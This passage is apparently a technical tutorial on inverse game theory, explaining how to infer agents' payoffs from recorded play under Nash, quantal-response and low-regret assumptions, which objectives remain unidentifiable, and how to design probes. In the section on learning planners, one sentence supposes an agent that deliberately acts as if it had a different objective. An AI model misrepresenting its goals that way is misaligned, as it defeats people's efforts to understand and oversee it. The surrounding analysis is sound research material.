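Ignoring Column's payoffs also leads to bad predictions. Suppose *x* doubles from 9 to 18. An observer might assume Column will keep playing Heads 10% of the time. Heads would then earn Row 1.8 on average and Tails 0.9, so the observer predicts that Row will always play Heads. But in the new equilibrium, Column plays Heads about 5% of the time, and Row still plays it half the time.

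Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, extended the maximum entropy idea to games. They replaced optimality with low *regret*, the amount a player could have gained by changing its moves while the others kept theirs. They assumed that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights. Their method chooses the most spread-out (maximum entropy) prediction that has no more regret than the observed behaviour under any possible weights. It can therefore predict what players will do without first estimating the weights.

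The researchers tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes. The drivers cared mostly about time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to overtake it. When the researchers added a new highway, the method's prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that ignores the drivers' responses to one another. A forecaster who knew the drivers' true behaviour would have had an error of about 2.7.

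A second test used real decisions by six hotel chains to open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. The method reduced prediction error by 6.3% compared with counting outcomes. A single-agent version of maximum entropy IRL reduced it by 4.3%, so accounting for the chains' interaction helped. But nobody knew the chains' true payoffs, so the test couldn't show whether the method had inferred them correctly.

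### Estimating payoffs from imperfect play

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, tried to recover the payoffs themselves. They gave three reasons why Nash equilibrium is a poor model for this. It often gives some moves a probability of zero, although real players make them. A game may have several equilibria, and the observer has to guess which one the players are playing. And a tiny change in the payoffs can change the equilibrium abruptly, so a program can't improve its estimate of the payoffs by small adjustments.

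They used quantal response instead. If *u*(*a*) is the average payoff from move *a*, given what the other players are doing, then

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(λ*u*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the available moves *b*. With λ = 1, a move that earns one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely. With λ = 2, it is 7.4 times as likely. Everyone follows this rule at once in a quantal response equilibrium, so each player's probabilities depend on the others'.

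With only two moves, the formula becomes simpler. Write logit(*p*) for log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the game of Heads and Tails,

logit(*p*) = λ(*qx* − (1 − *q*)) for Row, and
logit(*q*) = λ(1 − 2*p*) for Column.

If λ = 1 and *x* = 9, the only solution is *p* ≈ 0.894 and *q* ≈ 0.313. Row now plays Heads much more than half the time, because a quantal-response player leans towards whatever pays more. Its own moves therefore carry information about *x*, which they didn't in the Nash equilibrium. Solving Row's equation for *x* gives

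*x* = (logit(*p*)/λ + 1 − *q*) / *q*.

The observer counts how often each player chooses Heads and puts the two frequencies into the formula. Since logit(0.894) is about 2.13, the result is (2.13 + 0.687)/0.313 = 9, which is the correct value.

An observer who assumes that λ = 2 estimates *x* as (1.07 + 0.687)/0.313, or about 5.6. This observer overestimates how sharply Row responds to payoffs, so a smaller prize seems enough to explain how often Row plays Heads. More data wouldn't correct the mistake. With the right λ, chance variation would typically put the estimate off by about 0.6 in 1,000 rounds and about 0.06 in 100,000. Assuming λ = 2 puts it off by 3.4 in either case.

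This observer could discover the mistake from Column's play, because Column's payoffs are known. If λ were 2, Column would respond to Row's play by choosing Heads 17% of the time, but it chooses Heads 31% of the time. Column's equation gives λ = logit(*q*)/(1 − 2*p*) = 1. This check works only if both players have the same λ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) is about the harder problem of estimating rewards and rationality together.

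Larger games have no such simple formula, so Ling and colleagues wrote a program that estimates the payoffs by repeated adjustment. It starts with estimated payoffs, computes the quantal response equilibrium, and calculates how probable the recorded moves would be. It then uses calculus to find how a small change in each payoff would alter that probability, adjusts the payoffs to raise it, and repeats the process. Ling and colleagues fixed λ at 1 throughout.

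One test was a security game in which a defender divides five guards between two targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The program estimated the value of each target from the defender's moves alone. The game was zero-sum, so those values were the defender's losses as well as the attacker's gains. Another test was a poker game in which each player gets a single card. This time the program was given the payoffs and estimated how the deck was stacked. Ling and colleagues point out that the same method could recover what players *believe* about the deck, even if those beliefs are wrong. A surprising bet may reflect a mistaken belief about the deck instead of an unusual objective, and an observer who is wrong about what a player believes may misread the payoffs.

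Better predictions of strategies did not always come with better payoff estimates. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, increasing the number of observations from 2,000 to 5,000 made the predicted strategies much more accurate but did not improve the payoff estimates.

### Keeping more than one possible game

Ling and colleagues' program produces a single estimate. Martin and Sandholm (2021), in *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation*, instead apply Bayes' rule to whole games. For each candidate game, they use either Nash or quantal response equilibrium to compute how the players would behave. They then multiply the probabilities of all the recorded moves and of the changes in the game that followed.

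There are too many candidate games to check all of them, so the researchers draw a sample. They start a hundred "walkers" at different sets of payoffs and propose random steps for each, accepting a step more readily if the new payoffs fit the record better. After enough steps, the walkers' positions are approximately a sample from the posterior.

Keeping several possible games in mind matters when someone has to act on the result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first of two options yields 1 and the second yields 0, and a 40% chance that the first yields 0 and the second yields 2. Someone who considers only the likelier game chooses the first option, which has an average payoff of 0.6, even though the second averages 0.8.

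Martin and Sandholm tested this on small random games, using ten episodes of ten moves by players with λ = 10. They then used the method's results to recommend a strategy for one of the players. Strategies based on the sampled games did better than strategies based on the single most likely game, and better than imitating the player. This held even when they reversed the sign of every reward, which makes imitation useless. But the program was given the rule the players used to make their choices, including their λ, which a real observer usually doesn't know.

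### A two-step estimate and its results

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids solving the game repeatedly. Like the formula for *x*, the method relies on a property of quantal response: the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that a player chooses each of two moves is proportional to the difference in the moves' average payoffs.

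The first step is to count how often each player makes each move. The second is to write an equation for each move *a* other than the player's first:

average payoff of *a* − average payoff of move 1 = (1/λ) × log(frequency of *a* / frequency of move 1).

The observed frequencies of the other player's moves give the averages on the left. If one player has *m* moves and the other has *n*, there are *m* + *n* − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues assume a zero-sum game in which each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, so the equations are linear in the unknown weights. They fit the weights by least squares. In effect, this estimates payoffs from the logarithms of move frequencies, so rare moves need a lot of data. Seeing a move twice instead of once in 1,000 rounds changes its estimated payoff as much as seeing another move 400 times instead of 200.

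The researchers simulated between 1,000 and a million rounds of two games, repeating each experiment 100 times. In the first game, one player had four moves, the other had six, and two weights were unknown. The estimated payoffs approached the true ones, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. In the second game, both players had six moves, and six weights were unknown. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones because other weights explained the same play, but the behaviour implied by the estimates still approached the players' real behaviour.

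A third experiment used a game with several stages, in which each move affects what happens next. The observer has to separate the immediate reward for a move from the value of the position it leads to, which means also estimating how the game moves from one position to another.

| Plays of the game observed | Error in estimated rewards | Error in implied behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
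| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The two errors are on different scales, but we can compare how quickly they fall. With ten times as much data, the error in behaviour fell by about two thirds and the error in rewards by about two fifths. Someone who judged the method by its predictions of behaviour would overestimate how much it had learned about the players' objectives.

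All these players were simulations that followed the quantal response formula exactly, with a λ the researchers supplied. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how far a human player or a trained program departs from them. When several sets of payoffs fit, a more cautious approach is to report them all. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how much data that takes.

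### Players who are still learning

Equilibrium also requires the players to have settled on their strategies. Advertisers bidding for space beside search results may never do so, since their rivals and the popularity of search terms keep changing. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore assume only that an advertiser learns well enough to have low regret, meaning that its changing bids did nearly as well over the whole period as the best fixed bid would have.

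In these auctions, an advertiser pays only when someone clicks on its advertisement. Let *v* be the value of a click to the advertiser, which the observer wants to know. For any alternative bid, let ΔP be the change in the average number of clicks and ΔC the change in average cost if the advertiser had always made that bid. If its average regret is at most ε, then

*v* × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε for every alternative bid.

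Suppose that a higher bid would have brought ten more clicks a day and cost $30 more. If the advertiser has no regret, those clicks were worth at most $30 to it, so its value per click, *v*, is at most $3. A lower bid would have lost ten clicks and saved $20, so *v* is at least $2. If the observer allows regret of up to $5 a day, the range widens to between $1.50 and $3.50. The observer doesn't need to know how the advertiser learns or what it expects its rivals to do.

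Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to data from Microsoft's search advertising. They inferred that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below what a click was worth to them. In each advertiser's account, regret was close to zero for some listings, as if the advertiser had found the best bid. It was considerably higher for most, which suggested that the advertiser was still learning.

It is hard to check estimates of what a click is worth to real advertisers, because the true values are unknown. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the regret-based method on an experimental advertising auction in which they had assigned each human player a value. The method did at least as well as methods that assume equilibrium. Their follow-up, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), replaced the strict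 limit on regret with the assumption that players are more likely to play in ways that give them lower regret. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) also assumes that players learn, but lets the observer pay them to change their incentives.

### Choosing a model of choice

The table below shows the result of applying each assumption to the same record of Heads and Tails. Row chose Heads 89.4% of the time, and Column chose it 31.3% of the time. The true value of *x* was 9.

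| Assumption | Estimate of *x* |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, using Column's moves | 2.2 |
| Quantal response, λ = 2 | 5.6 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 9.0 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.5 | 15.8 |
| Row's average regret is at most 0.1 a round | 1.8 to 5.2 |
| Row's average regret is at most 0.23 a round | 1.4 to 9.1 |

Assuming Nash equilibrium doesn't require a λ, but it doesn't allow for mistakes by the players. The assumption suits programs that compute a near-equilibrium strategy, as some poker programs do, if their opponents play equally well. Here the observer should have rejected it, because at equilibrium Row would have played Heads half the time. Even when the assumption holds, a single observed equilibrium can leave many of the payoffs undetermined, as *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows.

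Quantal response is the better choice for players who have settled into a way of playing but still make mistakes. The observer needs an estimate of λ, ideally from decisions by the same agent where the payoffs are already known. The formula also assumes that players make large mistakes, measured by lost payoff, less often than small ones. A poker player who consistently overrates an opponent's hands makes large mistakes often, and an observer using the formula will interpret them as something the player wants.

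Assuming low regret requires the least about how players choose and suits players who are still learning, but the range of payoffs it gives may be wide. The range also depends on the regret limit the observer sets. Row's actual regret was just under 0.23 a round, so a limit of 0.1 excludes the true value of *x*. The observer also has to calculate what other moves would have earned if everyone else had made the same moves. An advertising platform can do this because it has all the bids. The calculation means much less in a StarCraft match, because the opponent would have responded to a different army.

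When none of the assumptions is clearly right, an observer can try several and see which conclusions hold under all of them. The estimates in the table range from 1.4 to 15.8, so the size of Row's prize is very uncertain. But all of them are above 1, which is what Row gets when both players choose Tails, so the observer can be fairly confident that Row would rather match on Heads than on Tails.

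## Finding the objectives that the record cannot tell apart

A longer record reduces some of the uncertainty about an agent's payoffs, but some would remain even if the record were endless. An objective is *identifiable* from a given kind of record if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. Otherwise, an observer can at best recover the *feasible set*, which contains every objective that fits the observed behaviour under the assumed model of choice. Knowing this set helps the observer see which conclusions are safe and which need a different kind of evidence.

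### Different payoffs, same behaviour

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change what an optimal agent does. With quantal response, doubling the payoffs makes the agent favor better actions more strongly, but halving λ cancels the effect exactly. So an observer who knows neither the payoffs nor λ cannot distinguish a careful player in a low-stakes game from a careless one in a high-stakes game. In the Heads and Tails example, the observer could estimate λ only because it already knew most of the payoffs.

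*Blind Inverse Game Theory* handles this by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated payoffs are all off by the same factor, but their proportions are still right. In simulations with 20 moves a side and eight unknown weights, the estimated proportions stayed accurate when the assumed size ranged from a tenth to ten times the true size. An observer might therefore learn that an agent values one outcome three times as much as another without learning how much it values either.

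A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, with zero for situations in which the game is over. Then replace each reward *r* with

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the situation before the move, *s*′ is the situation after it, and γ is the agent's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

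As a check, suppose an agent can attack immediately, which ends the game, or build a workshop first and attack on the next move. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 2 at the start and 10 once the workshop exists.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Build the workshop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Attack from the workshop | 8 | 8 + 0 − 10 = −2 |

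Under the original rewards, attacking at once earns 5 and building first earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. After shaping, the totals are 3 and 7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 5.2. Each plan has lost 2, so building is still better by 2.2. An optimal agent builds under both sets of rewards, and a quantal-response agent with λ = 1 builds 90% of the time under both. The plans lose the same amount because shaping adds a situation's discounted potential when the agent enters it and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting position, which all plans share.

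The shaped and original rewards suggest different descriptions of the agent, and no record of its moves could favour either. Read as likes and dislikes, the shaped rewards suggest that the agent loves workshops and hates attacking from them, while the original rewards suggest that it cares only about attacking.

Adding a constant is harmless if it applies once to every finished game, but not if it applies to every step of a game that the agent can end early. Subtracting 3 from each of the original rewards makes attacking at once worth 2 and building first worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. The agent now attacks at once, because building first takes an extra step and so incurs a second subtraction.

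Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain ambiguous about the objective of an agent acting alone, even with unlimited data. If the agent's noisy choices follow the exponential formula with a known λ, only two ambiguities remain in the situations it can reach. One is potential shaping. The other is how a move's reward varies across its possible results, because behaviour depends only on the move's average reward.

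Suppose an attack succeeds half the time. One agent gets a reward of 4 for attacking, whatever happens, and another gets 8 if the attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. Attacking is worth an average of 4 to both, so they behave identically. If the chance of success falls to 10%, attacking is still worth 4 to the first agent but only 0.8 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds change, a reward that fits the old record perfectly may imply any average reward for the affected moves. An observer can avoid this by assuming that rewards depend only on the situation and the move, but can't confirm that assumption from the old record.

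### What mistakes reveal

A perfect player reveals less about its payoffs than one that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the observer in the workshop example knows that attacking at once is worth 5 but doesn't know *x*, the reward for attacking from the workshop. A perfect player always builds if 0.9*x* is more than 5, so from its record the observer can conclude only that *x* is at least 5.6, and can't tell 6 from 6,000. A quantal-response player makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose it more. With λ = 1, it builds 90% of the time if *x* is 8 but only 60% of the time if *x* is 6, so the observer can estimate *x* from how often it builds.

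Mistakes also take a player into positions that a perfect player avoids. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's play leaves its payoffs almost unrestricted in positions it never visits. An agent that follows the exponential formula eventually tries every move, so unlimited data would include every position it can reach.

These benefits depend on the agent making a mistake less often the more it would lose by it. An agent that presses a random key one time in ten makes serious and minor mistakes equally often, so we can't infer anything about its payoffs from how often it makes each one.

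### More payoffs than equations

An observer of a game may also have too few equations to determine the payoffs. When the players of a zero-sum game have *m* and *n* moves, the two-step method of Liao and colleagues gives *m* + *n* − 2 equations for up to *mn* different payoffs. With three moves each, that is four equations for up to nine payoffs, and with ten moves each, it is 18 equations for up to 100.

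Without the missing equations, very different games can be impossible to tell apart. The table shows Row's payoffs in two zero-sum games, in which Column loses whatever Row gains.

| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

With λ = 1, Left and Right give Column the same average payoff in both games, so Column plays each half the time. Up then earns Row 1.1 on average and Down earns 0, so Row plays Up 75% of the time in both games. Row prefers Up against Left in both games, but against Right it prefers Up in Game 1 and Down in Game 2. If Column switched to playing Right every time, Row would still play Up 75% of the time in Game 1 but only about 5% of the time in Game 2. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that watching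 one fixed pairing can fail to show which objective a player has, however long the record.

Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by treating each payoff as a weighted sum of *d* known features. They prove that only one set of weights fits the equations if and only if *d* of the equations are independent, a condition called *rank d*. Having *d* or more equations may not be enough, because some may repeat information in the others. For example, if every move that gains a square of territory also gains two coins, no amount of play will show how much the agent values each one separately. Large games can have this problem too. In their simulation with six moves a side, ten equations did not determine six weights, so at most five of the equations can have been independent.

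When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues suggest reporting a region instead of a single estimate. They keep all the weights that satisfy the equations within a tolerance, and limit the weights' overall size to keep the region bounded. As the record grows, they tighten the tolerance and the region shrinks towards the feasible set. It doesn't shrink to a point, because all the weights in that set satisfy the equations.

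Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium can reveal even less. Freihaut and Ramponi use a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and 0 if they choose differently. If an observer sees both hunters choose stag every time and assumes they are playing a Nash equilibrium, the observer can infer only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The payoffs when the partner chooses hare could be anything. For example, the observed play also fits a game in which each hunter gets −1 when both choose hare. The hunters would never settle on hare together in that game, although doing so is also an equilibrium in the real one.

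Noisy play reveals more about the hunters' payoffs. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, hunters with rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1 hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time, respectively. An observer who knows these parameters and that the hunters have the same payoffs gets two equations. Solving them shows that hunting stag is better by 3 when the partner hunts stag, and hunting hare is better by 1 when the partner hunts hare. If the hunters had been equally rational, they would have played identically and the two equations would have been the same.

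Those two differences are enough to predict a hunter's response to any partner in this game, but not to determine whether the hunter cares what happens to its partner. Suppose a hunter gets an extra 5 whenever its partner hunts stag, whatever the hunter does. The bonus adds equally to both of the hunter's options, so it never affects the choice between them. The bonus would matter if the hunter could influence its partner, for example by paying or deceiving it. More generally, we cannot tell whether an agent wants another player to succeed from moves that cannot affect that success.

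A stronger assumption can make the payoffs identifiable. Freihaut and Ramponi consider zero-sum games in which each payoff is the sum of two parts, one for each player's move. Noisy play then determines the value of each move up to a constant. An observer who applied this assumption to the record of Up and Down would infer Game 1 as the only answer, which would be wrong if the players were really in Game 2.

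### Goals and competence

All of these results assume that the agent's competence is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know it and sees only the agent's policy. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns the agent's reward into a policy, including its skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward.

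Suppose poker player A folds every hand to B, even unbeatable ones. Each row below explains all the folds.

| A's objective | A's planner |
|---|---|
| Give chips to B | Choose the best move for the objective |
| Keep chips from B | Choose the worst move for the objective |
| Nothing | Make these moves whatever the objective |
| Make exactly these moves | Choose the move with the highest immediate reward |

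Watching A at more tables may not help, because a player who wants to keep chips from B but always picks the worst move for that goal will play the same way, at every table, as a player who wants to give B chips and always picks the best move.

Assuming that the simplest explanation is the most likely does little to identify A's objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given A's policy, a short program can construct the "nothing" explanation or the "exactly these moves" explanation, so both are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the objective and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes an objective from its opposite.

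They conjecture that a realistic explanation is usually longer, because it has to specify the agent's biases. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of these people's preferences would have to give the strength of this effect and explain why it was greater for chocolate than for wine. They also acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. But choosing a language for that reason would require already knowing which explanation is realistic.

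Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about which goals or behaviour are reasonable, and that these can't come from the observed behaviour itself. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

Some of these assumptions are easy to justify for a trained program. Reinforcement learning makes agents better at obtaining reward, so it is very unlikely to produce one that reliably does the opposite of what it is trying to do. We can therefore dismiss the theory that AlphaStar was trying to lose and was extremely bad at it, even though its victories fit that theory. This evidence comes from outside the record of play, and it is weaker against subtler explanations, such as an agent that tries to win but consistently overrates one unit.

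Another reply is to learn the agent's planner from tasks in which its objective is known. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who has seen the same student underestimate other tasks can tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later, which an observer who treats the missed deadline as random error cannot do.

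The researchers tested the idea with simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents, for example, were overconfident about avoiding accidents, and others gave in to small rewards near their path. They trained a neural network to reproduce an agent's moves in tasks where they knew the rewards. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's moves in other tasks. In a second version, the researchers knew none of the rewards and assumed only that the agent was close to optimal.

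Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the network planned less accurately than a standard exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

Learning a planner also requires the agent to plan the same way in tasks where we know its objective and in tasks where we don't. Shah and colleagues point out that people may have different biases in different kinds of task. An agent that deliberately acts as if it had a different objective would also violate this requirement.

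### Goals and beliefs

An agent may also appear to have a different goal because it is wrong about what other players want. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, describe two cars side by side, one of which wants to move into the other's lane. Each driver is wrong about which lane the other is aiming for, so both hold back and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes. This conclusion would fit the record but lead to wrong predictions once the misunderstanding ends.

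Most inverse game theory makes this assumption, which Khan and colleagues call level-1 inference. In their level-2 alternative, each agent has its own objective and a guess at everyone else's. It works out an equilibrium of the game it thinks it is in and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. The observer looks for the objectives and guesses that best explain everyone's moves. With two drivers, there are four objectives and guesses to estimate instead of two objectives, and with ten there are 100 instead of ten.

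For a class of games with simple dynamics and costs, Khan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of the best level-1 explanation. The limit depends on how much the agents' pictures of the game differ, and more data would not remove it. In simulated driving, their method found misunderstandings that level-1 inference missed. But its search can settle on an explanation that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. And if a driver would behave the same way whatever it thought the other driver wanted, the observer cannot recover what the driver thought.

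In poker, suppose the pot contains 30 chips and A must pay 10 to stay in. If there is no more betting, calling is profitable when A's chance of winning is above 25%. A might fold because it thinks B hardly ever bluffs and puts its own chance at 10%, or because it wants B to have the 30 chips. If A then sees B bluff several times, it should start calling if it was mistaken, but not if it is B's accomplice. But if A always folds and nobody else calls, B never has to show its cards. A mistaken belief could then last forever, and an observer could not tell from even an endless record of folds whether A was mistaken or helping B.

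### The limits of quantal response

Quantal response seems to avoid some of these problems, since it allows for mistakes and still connects moves to payoffs. How much it helps depends on what the observer assumes about the mistakes. In its general form, the theory adds a random error, which averages zero, to each move's average payoff, and the player chooses the move with the highest total. The exponential formula follows if the errors are independent and come from one particular distribution.

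*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the observer leaves the distribution of the player's errors open, quantal response can fit even a player who usually chooses the worse action. Suppose Down pays 1 more than Up, but a player chooses Up 95% of the time. Quantal response produces exactly this behaviour if the player overrates Up by 1.5 on 95% of occasions and underrates it by 28.5 on the other 5%, and these errors average zero.

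Haile and colleagues prove that a construction like this works for any single game and any behaviour in which every move has some chance of occurring. It still works if the observer assumes that the errors for different moves are independent, or that they have the same distribution, but not if the observer assumes both. Their concern was that, in experiments with known payoffs, a good fit might not be evidence for the theory. For an observer trying to infer payoffs, the result means that every set of payoffs fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's unrestricted planner has the same effect as these unrestricted errors.

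If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, a player chooses better moves more often, so the observer can at least rank the player's moves by average payoff. The exponential formula is much stricter, because the observer can adjust only λ to make a given set of payoffs fit.

Observers can also check their assumptions by comparing several games. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if an experimenter varies the prizes while a player's errors and attitude to money stay the same, the player's choices can reveal both, and can also show that quantal response is false. In their experiment, people played a matching game like Heads and Tails. They rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions, but for only 30% when they allowed more flexible errors and attitudes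 to money.

The participants made small and very large errors more often than the exponential formula predicts, and moderate errors less often. They also tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen. An observer who relied on the formula would have mistaken this habit for a preference. The researchers could detect it because they had set the prizes themselves. An observer of an agent with an unknown objective would need some tasks where the agent's payoffs are equally clear.

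### Which ambiguities matter

Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless for a given question if every objective that fits the record leads to the same answer. The table applies the test to predicting behaviour in new situations.

| What the record leaves open | When it would change the prediction |
|---|---|
| The overall size of the payoffs | Someone adds an incentive of known size, such as a cash prize |
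| Potential shaping | Never, if the agent's discount factor stays the same |
| How a move's reward depends on its result | The odds of each result change |
| Payoffs averaged over an opponent's moves | The opponent plays differently |
| Payoffs that depend only on another player's move | The agent becomes able to influence that player |
| Payoffs in positions the agent never reached | The agent reaches them |
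| An objective and planner, or the reverse of both | The agent's competence changes |
| An unusual goal or a mistaken belief | The agent learns the truth |

The gap between predicting an agent's play and knowing its goal is widest when an observer has both the objective and the planner reversed. The observer can still predict A's folds perfectly at every table, but would do exactly the wrong thing when trying to help A get what it wants. Potential shaping is harmless for both prediction and assistance, as long as nobody reads the individual rewards as separate goals.

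An observer can use the following checklist before reporting an objective:

1. Write down everything the model of choice takes as given, including λ, the agent's beliefs and how well it plans.
2. Treat objectives that differ only by rescaling, a constant per game or potential shaping as the same objective.
3. Count the unknown payoffs and the independent equations. If there are too few equations, report the feasible set.
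4. List the opponents, odds and positions that the record doesn't include.
5. Try to construct rivals that fit equally well, including the opposite objective with a different planner, a wish for another player to succeed, and an ordinary objective combined with a mistaken belief.
6. For each rival that fits, check whether it would change the answer to the question being asked. If it would, look for a situation in which it predicts a different move.

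## Choosing situations in which the candidate objectives lead to different moves

Two objectives that fit the same record of play may lead to different moves in another situation. An observer who can set up the game can create such a situation, called a *probe*, instead of waiting for it to occur. A probe might involve an unusual opponent, a new map or a different prize.

### How much evidence one decision provides

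Suppose two candidate objectives predict that an agent will make a certain move with probabilities 0.60 and 0.50, and the first is true. Each time the agent makes the move, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first objective by 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. Each time it does something else, the rule multiplies them by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the average evidence per decision is

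0.60 × ln(1.2) + 0.40 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020.

One *nat* of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, so the observer needs about 229 decisions on average. About 7% of records of this length would still favour the wrong objective.

A probe that moves the predictions further apart needs far fewer decisions.

| Probability of the move under the true objective | Probability under its rival | Nats per decision | Decisions for odds of 100 to 1 |
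|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 229 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.758 | 3 |

An observer who only watches may eventually see the same situations, but they could be rare. If the 0.90 and 0.50 situation comes up once in 50 games and nothing else distinguishes the two objectives, the observer needs about 650 games to see 13 such decisions.

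### When one pair of strategies reveals nothing

The top row of the table can describe an entire record. Bergerault and colleagues study games in which a *leader* commits to a strategy and a *follower* responds according to the quantal response formula. The leader is also the observer, and tries to learn the follower's payoffs from its responses.

Their proof that one pair of strategies can be uninformative uses a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. The numerical values here are added for illustration. The follower may be a seeker, which gets 0.75 if the choices match and 0.25 if they differ, or a hider, which gets the reverse. If the leader chooses each number half the time, both options earn the follower 0.5 on average in either role. A seeker and a hider therefore both choose at random, and no number of rounds can distinguish them. If the leader always chooses 1 instead, and λ is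 4, a seeker chooses 1 in 88% of rounds and a hider in 12%. About three rounds then give odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the true role.

Not knowing the follower's role can substantially reduce the leader's payoff. Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. It should always choose 1 against a seeker and always choose 0 against a hider, which would earn it 0.88 a round in either case. If it doesn't know the role, any strategy it picks will earn at least 0.38 less than this against one of the two. Bergerault and colleagues prove that an observer who samples only one pair of strategies can face a problem like this whichever leader strategy it uses. No method can then guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, even with unlimited data.

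They therefore ask for *strategic identifiability*, which is less demanding than recovering the exact payoffs. Roughly, an estimated reward is good enough if a leader who plans with it does about as well against the real follower as a leader who knows the true reward. Some ambiguities then don't matter. For example, the leader can ignore a bonus like the hunter's in the stag-and-hare game, which depended only on the other player's move.

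But that bonus matters to someone who wants to know whether the follower wishes the leader well. Freihaut and Ramponi warn that payoffs that fit the same equilibrium can even imply different kinds of games. An estimate can therefore be good enough for playing against an agent without showing what the agent wants for others.

### Using each response to choose the next probe

Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that λ is known. It estimates the weights in a loop:

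1. Play a varied set of leader strategies as a warm-up.
2. Find the weights that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. Use those weights to calculate how much a response to each possible leader strategy would reduce the remaining uncertainty.
4. Play the most informative strategy, record one response and return to step 2.

The calculation in step 3 uses *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the follower's choices are to small changes in the weights. With two options and one unknown weight, it equals

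λ² × *p*(1 − *p*) × *D*²,

where *p* is the probability that the follower chooses the first option and *D* is the difference between the options in the relevant feature. If λ and *D* are both 1, the information is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99. One response from an undecided follower is therefore worth about 25 from a follower that is nearly certain.

This is consistent with the table, even though the best probe there made the true objective predict a move with a probability of 0.90. The table compares two distinct candidates, while the algorithm estimates a number. To measure how much an agent values a coin, an observer should offer an alternative that the agent finds almost equally attractive, because a small error in the estimate will then noticeably change the predicted choices.

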